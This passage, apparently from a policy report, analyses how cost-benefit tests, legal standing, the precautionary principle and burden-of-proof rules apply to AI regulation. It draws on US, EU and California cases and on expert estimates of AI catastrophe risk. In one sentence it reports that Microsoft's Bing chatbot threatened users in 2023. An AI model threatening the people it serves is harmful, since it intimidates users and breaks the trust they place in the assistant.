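|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7% | 2%, falling to 1.1% for the distant future |
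| Distributional weights | No method for weighting by income | Allowed, with a suggested exponent |
| Whose gains and losses | Mainly those of people in the United States | Often those of people worldwide |

The law firm Bergeson & Campbell explains that the government dropped the 7% discount rate to reflect newer economic research. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* shows that the final text changed the draft's proposed rate from 1.7% to 2% but kept its distributional weights and global view.

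On 31 January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke the new text and reinstate the 2003 version, which gives less weight to harms far in the future. The 2003 version also keeps harms abroad out of an American agency's main total, though the agency can report them separately. If 80 million of the 100 million people who lose €3 lived outside the United States, the main total would include €60 million of their losses instead of €300 million.

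The same order, Executive Order 14192, also limits regulatory costs regardless of the benefits. An agency that proposes a new rule must identify at least ten existing rules to repeal. For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of new rules minus the savings from repeals had to be "significantly less than zero". For later years, the budget office sets a cost allowance for each agency. Trump issued a similar order in 2017 that required agencies to identify two rules to repeal for each new one, and President Biden revoked it in 2021.

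A cost cap can conflict with cost-benefit analysis. Suppose an agency adopts an AI safety rule that costs companies $100 million a year and prevents $1 billion of harm a year. To make room for it, the agency repeals ten old rules that cost $110 million a year and prevented $1.5 billion of harm. Companies save $10 million overall, so the agency stays within its cap, but society is $490 million a year worse off. Supporters of caps argue that agencies exaggerate the benefits of their own rules and neglect to remove bad ones. A cap addresses those problems, but it gives an agency no reason to repeal the rules that do the least good.

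Rules that concern national security or foreign affairs are exempt, which makes export controls on AI chips easier to adopt than, for example, a rule that protects job applicants from biased software.

### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency had to estimate what its new rules would cost and achieve. They require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity, assess the risks of certain uses of personal data, and let people opt out when software makes important decisions about them. The state gave final approval on 23 September 2025, and the rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making*. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions.

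*Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (Behnke, Chang and colleagues, 2024) put the first-year cost of the California Privacy Protection Agency's original proposal at $3.5 billion. The agency later narrowed the rules and published new ten-year estimates in its *Final Statement of Reasons*. It priced only one benefit, a reduction in cybercrime against businesses.

| Part of the rules | First-year cost, original proposal | Ten-year cost, final rules | Any benefits priced? |
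|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | About $2 billion | $3.4 billion | Yes |
| Automated decisions | $835 million | $448 million | No |
| Updates to older privacy rules | $369 million | $328 million | No |
| Risk assessments | $207 million | $621 million | Yes |

The $835 million estimate is less precise than it looks. Behnke and colleagues assumed that a business would need a software developer for four to six hours a day over 60 working days, at $91.14 an hour. They did not know how many businesses the rules on automated decisions would cover, so they calculated the cost for 25%, 50% and 100% of the 52,326 businesses subject to the state's privacy law and averaged the results.

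The California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) found no reliable way to put a monetary value on the benefits to consumers, such as more control over their data and less discrimination. Asking people what they would pay for privacy might not have helped, since the agency warned in its initial statement of reasons that cognitive biases can make consumers poor judges of risk.

Taken alone, the rules on automated decisions cost $448 million and have no benefits counted in dollars. They passed because the agency assessed them together with the cybersecurity audits. The total does not include the benefit to a job applicant who gets a human to correct a wrong decision.

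The same gap made weakening the rules look harmless. The agency limited them to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions, and then estimated that they would apply to 5,233 businesses, compared with an average of about 30,500 across the three earlier scenarios. The package's estimated cost fell because the excluded businesses would save money, but its estimated benefits did not fall to reflect the loss to people who could no longer opt out.

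The estimated total cost over ten years fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion. Part of the fall came from a new baseline rather than lighter duties. The agency decided that existing law already required businesses to use a recognised security framework, so it stopped counting some of the hours an audit would take as a cost of the new rules.

The agency's estimate of the benefits rose from $186 billion to $282 billion, even though it had narrowed the rules and delayed the audits. The agency explained that reductions in cybercrime would accumulate once the audits were fully in place. A simpler explanation is that the ten-year period had moved from 2027–2036 to 2028–2037. Dropping 2027, worth $1.5 billion in the first estimate, and adding 2037, worth $111 billion in the second, could account for the whole increase.

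The $111 billion figure is itself hard to believe. Behnke and colleagues cite FBI figures showing that victims of internet crime in California reported nearly $2.2 billion in losses in 2023. Many victims do not report their losses, and cybercrime is growing, but the rules would still have to prevent fifty times the reported amount in a single year.

CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce, said that the estimated benefits rested on an arithmetic error and speculative assumptions. It relied on an analysis by Capitol Matrix Consulting (2024), which also argued that the cost estimate was too low because it covered only wages and contractors. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) lists other omissions, including businesses outside California that sell to its residents and productivity lost when people change their behaviour. CalChamber has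 a point about the benefits, but it wanted the costs to include predictions of how millions of people will react to an opt-out button, which are also speculative.

The comparison with other options is no more reliable. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* gives these ten-year totals:

| Option | Benefits | Costs |
|---|---|---|
| Final rules | $282 billion | $4.8 billion |
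| Less strict alternative | $60.1 billion | $7.8 billion |
| Stricter alternative | $186 billion | $19.6 billion |

A less strict alternative should not normally cost more than the rules themselves. The agency probably updated the figures for its rules but kept the original assessment's figures for the alternatives. As a result, nobody can tell from the form whether a weaker or stronger version would have done better.

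### The savings claimed for the Digital Omnibus

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus aims to save businesses money by relaxing or simplifying existing rules, including the GDPR and the AI Act. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimated that businesses would save up to €1.34 billion a year, plus a one-time €1.04 billion, or about €5 billion in total from 2027 to 2029. Public administrations would save another €1 billion.

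The Commission has also promoted a much larger figure for the digital "business wallets" it proposed alongside the Omnibus. Companies could use them to identify themselves and sign documents across the EU. The Commission says on its website that the wallets could save up to €150 billion a year. That figure is based on the assumption that every company uses one.

For the AI Act, the Commission put the savings at between €297 million and €433 million a year:

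| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €223 million |
| Delay the rules for high-risk systems | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Move some supervision to the EU's AI Office | 62 fewer officials × €60,000 | €3.7 million |
| Simplify documents for mid-sized companies | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
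| End registration of systems exempt from the high-risk rules | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

At least half of the total depends on an estimate of €1,000 per company for staff training. In the survey the Commission used, 36% of respondents put their yearly cost between nothing and €10,000, and the Commission chose a low average because large companies were over-represented. It subtracted nothing for mistakes that trained staff would have avoided.

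The staff document gives no precise figures for the GDPR changes, including the proposal on legitimate interest and AI, and describes their advantages in words. It gives no figures for the effects on people's rights either. It states that the GDPR changes would not harm fundamental rights and might even improve data protection, because companies could concentrate on riskier uses of data. It acknowledges that delaying the AI Act might make people wait longer for better protection of their rights. It describes this as proportionate because the rules could otherwise be unworkable or extremely expensive, which would restrict companies' freedom to do business.

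The Commission estimated how much companies would save if the rules were delayed until technical standards were ready, but not how many people biased hiring or credit systems would wrongly reject in the meantime.

In March 2026, the Jacques Delors Centre argued in *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* that the Commission had analysed only cost savings while claiming to have done a cost-benefit analysis. The think tank pointed out that the Commission's own guidelines warn against this, because savings can come at the expense of a rule's benefits. For example, ending the registration of exempt AI systems would save €148,500 a year in total, but make it harder for authorities and the public to learn which systems companies had exempted.

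According to the Jacques Delors Centre, the Commission argued in its November 2025 proposal that a full impact assessment was unnecessary. It described the changes as targeted and technical, with no real alternatives to compare, and said that the staff document covered the relevant effects. Duball (2026) reported in *McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates* that Michael McGrath, the responsible commissioner, said in November 2026 that simplification "does not mean deregulation".

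The Commission's case for skipping the assessment is reasonable for measures such as a single website for reporting cyberattacks. It does not work for changes to what counts as personal data or to people's right to see the data a company holds about them. Leaving the law alone was always an alternative to those changes.

An analysis of savings can miss what people lose, as the right of access shows. The Commission wants to let companies refuse access requests that people make abusively, for purposes other than data protection, and counts the time saved as a benefit. According to a European Trade Union Institute study described in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), the Omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for instance, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A company might call that a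 purpose other than data protection and refuse the requests, and nobody has estimated what the drivers would lose.

Parliament has not yet adopted a position on the GDPR changes, so its committees could still ask for an impact assessment of the most important ones. The Jacques Delors Centre thought this might take some months.

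## When an uncertain harm counts, and who has to prove it

A possible disaster can change the result of a cost-benefit analysis only if the analyst includes it. Courts and regulators often refuse to consider an uncertain harm until somebody shows that it is likely enough or has some scientific support. A harm that falls below this threshold gets no weight, however large it would be. Institutions set different thresholds, so one may consider a feared harm from an AI model that another dismisses.

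### Standing in American courts

US federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court considered injuries that had not happened yet. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups had challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They often spoke to such foreigners for work and expected the government to intercept some of their conversations.

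The Court ruled against them by five votes to four, holding that a future injury must be "certainly impending". The plaintiffs could not show that the government would target their contacts, that a special court would approve the surveillance or that the interception would succeed. They could hardly have shown more, because the government kept its targets secret. Some had paid to travel abroad and talk in person, but the majority held that people cannot create standing by spending money to avoid a hypothetical harm. The Court has since accepted a "substantial risk" as an alternative to a certainly impending injury, without saying how large a risk must be to count as substantial.

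*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) made it harder to claim damages for a risk that never materialised. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. It had sent businesses reports on 1,853 of them, and the Court let those people claim damages. The Court did not let the other 6,332 do so, although their files contained the same false alert, which it compared to an insulting letter left in a drawer. A risk of future harm can support a request for a court order, but not a claim for damages by itself.

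Under these rules, each of the 100 million people who lose €3 in the worked example would probably have standing, because losing even a few dollars is a concrete injury. The possible disaster costs each of them €5 a year on average, but a 1 in 10,000 chance is unlikely to count as a substantial risk.

An association with many members can sometimes get around this problem. In 2006, a federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group challenge a rule on a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Even the industry side estimated each person's lifetime risk of skin cancer from the rule at about 1 in 200,000, and the group's expert estimated it higher. Since the group had nearly half a million members, the court inferred that two to four of them would fall ill. The same argument works badly for a disaster that strikes everyone or no one. If the disaster had a 1 in 10,000 chance of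 happening each year, a group of 500,000 would average 50 victims a year but have none in almost every year.

Federal standing rules limit only which cases federal courts can hear. Congress and regulators can act on weaker evidence. State courts set their own rules, which matters for state-law claims such as those in the lawsuit nonprofits filed against AI developers in California in November 2026.

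### Hypothetical risks in European law

In the EU's courts, the plaintiff is often a company whose product a regulator has restricted. The company's loss is obvious, so the argument is about whether the regulator had enough evidence to act.

The leading case is *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002). In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The EU feared that bacteria on farms would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect humans, making related medicines ineffective. Pfizer, the world's only producer, pointed out that the EU's own scientific committee on animal nutrition had found no immediate risk to public health.

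The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban. It held that regulators may not act on "mere conjecture" but need not wait until a danger is proven or people fall ill. The available scientific data must support the claim of a risk, but need not settle whether it is real or how large it is. A regulator may disagree with its scientific committee if it gives scientific reasons of comparable weight. How much risk the public should accept is a political decision.

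The *Pfizer* test depends on the quality of the evidence, while the American test depends mainly on how likely the harm is. Good evidence of a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster could therefore justify an EU restriction without giving anyone standing in a US federal court. A regulator worried about chemical weapons could cite the drug discovery software that designed VX. It would be harder to justify a restriction by the risk of humans losing control of a future AI system, because much of the case for that risk rests on theoretical arguments and expert surveys. No EU court has decided whether these count as scientific data.

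### Weak and strong precaution

*Pfizer* applied the precautionary principle, which holds that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off action against a serious threat. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and "cost-effective measures" against them.

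People who argue about the principle often have different versions in mind. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, discuss three readings, which would have these effects on a dangerous AI model:

| Version | When the evidence is uncertain |
|---|---|
| Weak | The state may restrict the model |
| Strong | The state must take some action |
| Reversed burden of proof | The developer may not release the model until it shows that the model is safe |

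The weak version of the precautionary principle mainly protects regulators from lawsuits by companies and complaints by trading partners. The version that reverses the burden of proof appears in the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature. It says activities should not proceed unless people fully understand their possible harmful effects, a standard few new technologies could meet.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong precaution is paralysing, because action and inaction both carry risks. Banning an AI model might delay a cure for a deadly disease, so a consistent believer in precaution would have to forbid both the model and the ban. But Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, an exception he calls the "Anti-Catastrophe Principle".

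Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends a similar rule called maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the worked example, the worst outcome of allowing the model is a €5 trillion disaster, and the worst outcome of banning it is losing €300 million a year in net benefits. Maximin therefore favours a ban.

The rule would give the same answer if the chance of disaster were one in a billion and the expected cost only €5,000 a year. Tokson sensibly avoids this result by limiting maximin to "nontrivial" risks, but this brings back the threshold problem, because somebody has to decide which risks are trivial without being able to calculate them.

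To show that AI passes, Tokson cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. The large 2023 survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts found that 38% to 51% gave such an answer, depending on how the question was worded. Even the lower figure shows widespread concern, but a researcher's guess about the whole future of AI is weak evidence of whether a particular model is dangerous.

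### The case against the CERN collider

In 2010, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a woman's request that it make the government act against the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator built near Geneva by CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research. She feared that the collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. According to BreakingNews.ie's *Large Hadron Collider unlikely to cause apocalypse, court rules*, she argued that Germany, as a member of CERN, had to get the energy of the experiments limited to a "harmless amount".

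In its decision of 18 February, the court refused to take up the case because she had not substantiated her complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) reports that the court found she could not coherently explain how the disaster she feared would happen. She did not have to prove that the disaster was likely, but she did have to show a conceivable link between the experiments and the damage. The court held that this applied even when the feared damage was the destruction of the Earth, and that a general distrust of the laws of physics was not enough. Otherwise, anyone could stop any research project by imagining a terrible enough result.

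Similar cases failed elsewhere, often before a court examined the physics. The European Court of Human Rights refused to block the collider's launch, according to Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine*. *LHC lawsuit case dismissed by US court* (2010) reported that an American appeals court rejected another claim in five paragraphs. The court held that a speculative fear of future harm does not give anyone standing to sue, and that the US government did not control the collider.

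A complaint about AI could be stronger than the one about the collider. The German court could point to "overwhelming" scientific opinion that the experiments were safe, but AI researchers disagree about the danger of advanced AI. Researchers have also described in some detail how a model could help someone make a weapon. That might be enough for a court to consider the complaint, but the applicant would still have to show that the state had failed in its duty to protect people.

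Most of the evidence of safety in the CERN cases came from CERN. When the woman tried again in the administrative courts, a court in Münster found no reason to doubt CERN's safety reports, according to Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules*. Relying on those reports was reasonable because physicists elsewhere could check the calculations. Outsiders often cannot check an AI developer's safety claims in the same way, because the developer controls access to the model and the internal test results.

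### The FTC changes its mind about Rytr

The FTC has taken conflicting positions on a much smaller harm. Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that used to include a tool for writing customer reviews and testimonials. In its September 2024 *Complaint*, the FTC accused Rytr of an unfair practice and of giving its customers the means to deceive people. A user who typed little more than "dog shampoo" received a review written as if by a delighted owner whose dog smelled better and shed less.

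Twenty-four subscribers had each used the tool to generate more than 10,000 reviews, and one produced over 83,000 for packing and moving services. The FTC argued that the tool's "likely only use" was to produce fake reviews, which would waste shoppers' money and take sales from honest businesses. It did not identify any review that a customer had posted or any shopper who had lost money. Rytr agreed to a settlement that banned it from offering such a tool, and the FTC made the settlement final that December. Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

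A year later, Ferguson was chairman. President Trump's AI Action Plan had told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". On 22 December 2025, Ferguson and the only other remaining commissioner, Mark Meador, cancelled the Rytr ban. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, they gave these reasons:

- **Harm.** The complaint did not allege that anyone had published the reviews, so it had not shown that the tool was likely to injure consumers.
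- **Knowledge.** It did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that customers were using the reviews to deceive people.
- **Benefits.** The tool had legitimate uses, such as writing a first draft, and the earlier commissioners had offered no evidence that these were negligible.
- **Innovation.** Without a violation of the law, the ban protected nobody and was a burden on a new industry.

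They also repeated Ferguson's objection that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils, printers and anything else people can use to write a false advertisement. According to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025), lawyers at Hogan Lovells found that the FTC had reopened only a handful of decisions on its own initiative in 25 years, nearly always to modify them.

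Consumer Reports (2024), an American consumer organisation, had already answered most of these arguments when the ban was still a proposal. It pointed out that the law covers practices "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC did not have to wait for victims. The tool invented details that the customer had not supplied, so even an honest user would get a false review and have to rewrite most of it. Consumer Reports accepted that ChatGPT could also write fake reviews, but considered it different because restrictions might damage its many other uses. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on the FTC’s Corporate Pardon of Rytr* (2025) called the reversal "a green light for scammers".

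The comparison with pencils is weak because a pencil does not make up a satisfied customer's experience. Ferguson and Meador also wrote that the complaint acknowledged the tool's use for first drafts. But the paragraph they cited says only that the tool produces "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly and with little user effort", and the complaint explicitly states that the tool has no significant legitimate use.

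They were right, however, that the FTC had not traced the reviews to any website. It is hard to think of an honest reason to generate 83,000 reviews of moving companies, so the harm was probably real, but the evidence did not show how large it was. The harm from fake reviews is spread across many shoppers, and someone who buys a bad shampoo cannot find out which program wrote the review. If the FTC has to show that reviews were published and caused losses before it acts, it will catch few such tools early.

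### A duty to regulate AI

Although the FTC could choose to drop the Rytr case, Druzin and colleagues argue that states may not ignore the risk that AI could cause human extinction. They first claim that the precautionary principle is now a general principle of international law. It started in environmental law, but treaties on chemicals and biotechnology have extended it to public health. Druzin and colleagues think it also applies to AI because many experts fear that AI could cause irreversible harm.

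Druzin and colleagues then connect precaution with the duty of due diligence. In 2011, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that states sponsoring deep-sea mining must take precautions if there are "plausible indications of potential risks", even when the scientific evidence is insufficient. They see a similar duty in the right to life. The United Nations Human Rights Committee interprets that right as requiring states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private companies, and a state can violate the right even if nobody dies.

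Each step is open to challenge, as Druzin and colleagues partly acknowledge. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general principle. The Human Rights Committee endorsed the precautionary approach only for environmental threats, and its interpretations do not bind states as a court judgment does. Druzin and colleagues cite its decision on islanders who complained that Australia was failing to protect them from rising seas. The committee considered dangers 10 to 15 years away, but its majority found no breach of the right to life. The European Court of Human Rights still requires a "real and imminent" risk under that right.

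Even if states have such a duty, it does not determine how strict they must be. A government could argue that it had met the duty by requiring developers to test their models and report the results.

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI now to address existential risks. He argues that AI's benefits are large and certain, while experts do not agree that the danger exists. He concludes that regulators should discount the danger for its low probability and wait until they know more. Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, similarly warn that precaution would slow economic growth and social progress.

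Discounting an unlikely disaster does not by itself justify ignoring it. After discounting for its probability, the €5 trillion disaster in the worked example still amounts to €500 million a year, more than the model's other net benefits. McGinnis must also argue that the probability is too low to matter or that regulation would not reduce it much. The benefits he expects from future AI are also forecasts. He is more convincing about strict rules such as a ban, which would give up large benefits, than about light ones such as a duty to report accidents.

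The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (2024) raises a different objection, that rules based on known risks can't prevent harms nobody can foresee. It recommends rules for specific uses of AI, along with insurance and ways to compensate people afterwards. This could work well for faulty software or a wrongly refused loan, but it offers little protection against a disaster that would bankrupt the developer and its insurer, or leave no one to compensate.

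### Who has to produce the evidence

The burden of proof matters most when evidence is missing. Suppose nobody can tell whether the invented model has a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 10 million chance of causing the disaster each year. At the higher probability, the model causes society an expected net loss of €200 million a year. At the lower one, the expected cost of the disaster is €500,000 a year, and society can expect a net gain of almost €300 million. The developer can release the model if the regulator has to prove that it is dangerous, but not if the developer has to prove that it is safe.

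Druzin and colleagues would place the burden of proof on developers, because developers know most about their products. They take this argument from Judge Christopher Weeramantry's 1995 dissent in an International Court of Justice case about French nuclear tests. They admit that reversing the burden does not yet have enough international support. In 2010 the court held that taking a precautionary approach to a treaty on the River Uruguay did not reverse the burden of proof.

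National laws already reverse the burden of proof for some products. A pharmaceutical company has to show that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. But researchers can test a medicine for its stated use in a trial, whereas people use a general-purpose AI model in ways its developer never considered. No test could show that all these uses are safe, so a literal duty to prove safety might amount to a ban.

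A less drastic option is to require developers to produce the evidence but require the regulator to show that a restriction is justified. Developers already write many of the first assessments, including those for the legitimate interest test, which lets them choose which harms to examine and how to describe them.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that asking for strong evidence before passing any rules can prevent that evidence from appearing. Companies have reasons to keep quiet about problems. Lawyers advise firms not to write down safety concerns, because an opponent could use the documents in court. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the behaviour but never published a report on the cause.

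The available evidence can also be skewed. Researchers can count openly offensive answers more easily than subtle bias, and many academics in the field have received money from technology companies. A good safety record may also be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it broke apart in 1986.

Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone limits on what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models. But they consider weak evidence a reason to adopt rules about how developers work, which they call process regulation, because these rules produce information. Their 15 proposals include registering models, reporting accidents, protecting whistleblowers and letting outsiders assess risks. In February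 2025, they judged that the EU had adopted nine of the 15 in full and five in part, and that the US federal government had adopted only one, an institute to study AI safety.

The case for waiting is better than its association with industry suggests. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers asked for strong evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and supported registering models and reporting incidents. Casper and colleagues complain that five of the seventeen had undisclosed ties to companies. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not refute the argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, of Princeton University, argue that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe because there are no past cases. A rule based on such an estimate might restrict the wrong models and be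 difficult to repeal.

Casper and colleagues also rely on the examples of tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies used calls for more research to delay action. They chose these examples knowing that the dangers turned out to be real. A fair comparison would include false alarms, such as the one over the CERN collider, where it was right not to stop the experiments without evidence of danger.

They also describe the cost of making a company register a model unnecessarily as "practically negligible". That is plausible for a registration form, but not for everything on their list. The risk assessments in California's privacy rules are estimated to cost $621 million over ten years. The total for a few AI developers would probably be much lower than for thousands of ordinary businesses, but regulators should still estimate it.

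Still, Casper and colleagues have the better argument about what to do first. Waiting helps only if someone is collecting the missing evidence, and developers often have reasons not to collect or publish it. A regulator that requires test results and accident reports now can decide later whether to restrict a model, and would have better grounds if it chose not to.

### Lobbying in Brussels and Washington

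Developers also have more money than most other groups to present their view of the evidence to legislators. In October 2025, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the lobbying spending that digital companies and their trade associations had declared in the EU's Transparency Register. It came to about €151 million a year, up from €113 million in 2023. Meta declared the most, at €10 million.

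OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on US federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. The number of organisations lobbying the federal government on AI rose from 458 to 648 over the same period, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that analyses the official disclosures.

None of these sums measures spending on AI rules alone. The European total covers all digital policy, and American companies have to list the subjects they lobby on but not how much they spend on each. The figures also do not show whether the lobbying worked or which side of a dispute it supported. But they show that lobbying is cheap compared with what is at stake. The developer in the worked example earns €400 million a year from its model and could match Meta's spending in Brussels with 2.5% of that.

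## Estimating the cost of an AI catastrophe

No AI system has yet killed millions of people or cost trillions of euros, so economists have no accident records they can use to estimate the cost of such a disaster. They can instead work out how likely a disaster would have to be to change a decision, or assume a probability and calculate how much society should give up to reduce it.

### Break-even analysis

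A break-even analysis starts with the decision and works back to the unknown number. Apart from the possible disaster, the invented model in the running example brings society a net €300 million a year. The disaster would cost €5 trillion. The two sides balance when:

yearly probability × €5 trillion = €300 million

The break-even probability is therefore 6 in 100,000, or about 1 in 16,700. If the disaster is more likely than that, the model costs society more than it brings in.

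A threshold helps when experts disagree, because the regulator only needs to know whether the probability of catastrophe is above or below it. If one expert estimates 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in 10,000, and both estimates are above the threshold, the model fails either way. If the second expert instead estimated 1 in 100,000, and that was below the threshold, the regulator would have a reason to investigate the disagreement.

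The answer also depends on the other figures in the example:

| Change to the example | Break-even probability per year |
|---|---|
| None | 6 in 100,000 |
| The disaster costs €50 trillion | 0.6 in 100,000 |
| The disaster costs €500 billion | 60 in 100,000 |
| The regulator could order the €50 million fix instead of a ban | 9 in 100,000 |
| A ban removes only half of the risk | 12 in 100,000 |

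The last row could apply if criminals kept using leaked copies of a banned model. At the example's probability of 10 in 100,000, a fully effective ban is worthwhile but a half-effective one is not, which a regulator would miss if it calculated only the first row.

Break-even analysis can't show whether the real probability is above or below the break-even point. Like any cost-benefit analysis, it also doesn't account for who gains and who bears the risk.

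### When a precaution pays

Regulators can apply the same reasoning to measures short of a ban. In October 2025 RAND, an American research organisation, published a report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger on AI disasters ranging from industrial accidents to human extinction. They asked what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify the costs. In its simplest form, a precaution pays if:

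cost < probability of the disaster × damage × share of the damage avoided

Whether a precaution is worth its cost depends heavily on the size of the accident it guards against. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. In a 2026 paper for RAND, Jackson puts the total cost at about $13 billion. Suppose a precaution costs $100 million a year and would halve the expected damage from an AI accident of that size. It pays for itself if such accidents would otherwise happen more than once in 65 years. If it halved the expected damage from a $5 trillion disaster instead, the threshold would be once in 25,000 years.

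An analyst can check the smaller estimate against past software failures, but has nothing comparable for the larger one. The share of the damage avoided is just as uncertain. If the precaution prevented 1% of the damage instead of half, the annual chance of the $5 trillion disaster would have to be above 1 in 500 to justify the precaution.

Some precautions avoid part of this problem because they also help in ordinary failures. For example, Jackson recommends that operators of power grids and other infrastructure keep a way to run their systems without AI. A regulator could justify part of the cost by pointing to outages that already happen, and would need to rely on an estimate of the harm from a catastrophe only for the rest.

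### How far expert estimates differ

Several people and groups have estimated the risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe, which would be far worse than the €5 trillion disaster because it would destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or in some other way. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites the philosophers Toby Ord and Joseph Carlsmith, who both put the risk at around 10% or more. Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) cites the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

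Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, gave a much lower figure in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The table's last column shows each estimate spread evenly over the years it covers.

| Who made the estimate | Event | Probability | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 5 in 100,000 |
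| AI specialists in the same tournament | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | 3% | 39 in 100,000 |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 105 in 100,000 |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe by 2070 | More than 10% | More than 215 in 100,000 |

The highest yearly figure is over 40 times the lowest. The 2026 survey of specialists described in the first section also produced probabilities above 5%, but for catastrophes that were not necessarily existential.

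The superforecasters greatly underestimated how fast AI would improve, so their figure may be out of date. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that AI researchers' survey answers have changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

Even with an agreed estimate of the risk from AI as a whole, a regulator could still be unsure how much a particular model contributes. Suppose AI as a whole had a 10% chance per century of causing the €5 trillion disaster, or about 1 in 950 a year. If the invented model were responsible for all of that risk, it would easily fail the break-even test. If it were one of 100 similar models that contributed equally, it would add about 1 in 95,000 a year and would pass.

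### Government spending under ordinary rules

Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend far more on preventing catastrophes, even if it applies only its usual cost-benefit rules. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people and assume the package would reduce the risk of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points over the decade.

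The world's population is below 9 billion, so each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley deliberately use a low value of a statistical life and a high discount rate:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in each American's risk of death | 0.1 percentage points × 5/9 | 0.055 percentage points |
| American lives saved on average | 0.055% × 330 million | 181,500 |
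| Value of those lives | 181,500 × $7 million | $1.27 trillion |
| Value today of a benefit ten years away | $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ | $646 billion |

The package's benefits therefore exceed its costs by almost $250 billion. The benefit is about $8 trillion with the Department of Transportation's main value of $11.8 million per life, a 3% discount rate and a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic.

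The result depends most on how much the package reduces the risk. To defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points, Shulman and Thornley imagine a vast number of possible worlds that reflect our uncertainty about our own, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in every thousand. This claim is based on judgement rather than measurement. If the true reduction were half as large, the cautious estimate of the benefit would fall to $323 billion, less than the package might cost.

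The paper estimates the total risk at about 1.85% per decade, using Ord's estimates for the three dangers. This makes a cut of 0.1 percentage points look modest, because it would remove only about a twentieth of the risk. But if the total risk were only 0.1%, the package would have to eliminate it completely to achieve the same cut.

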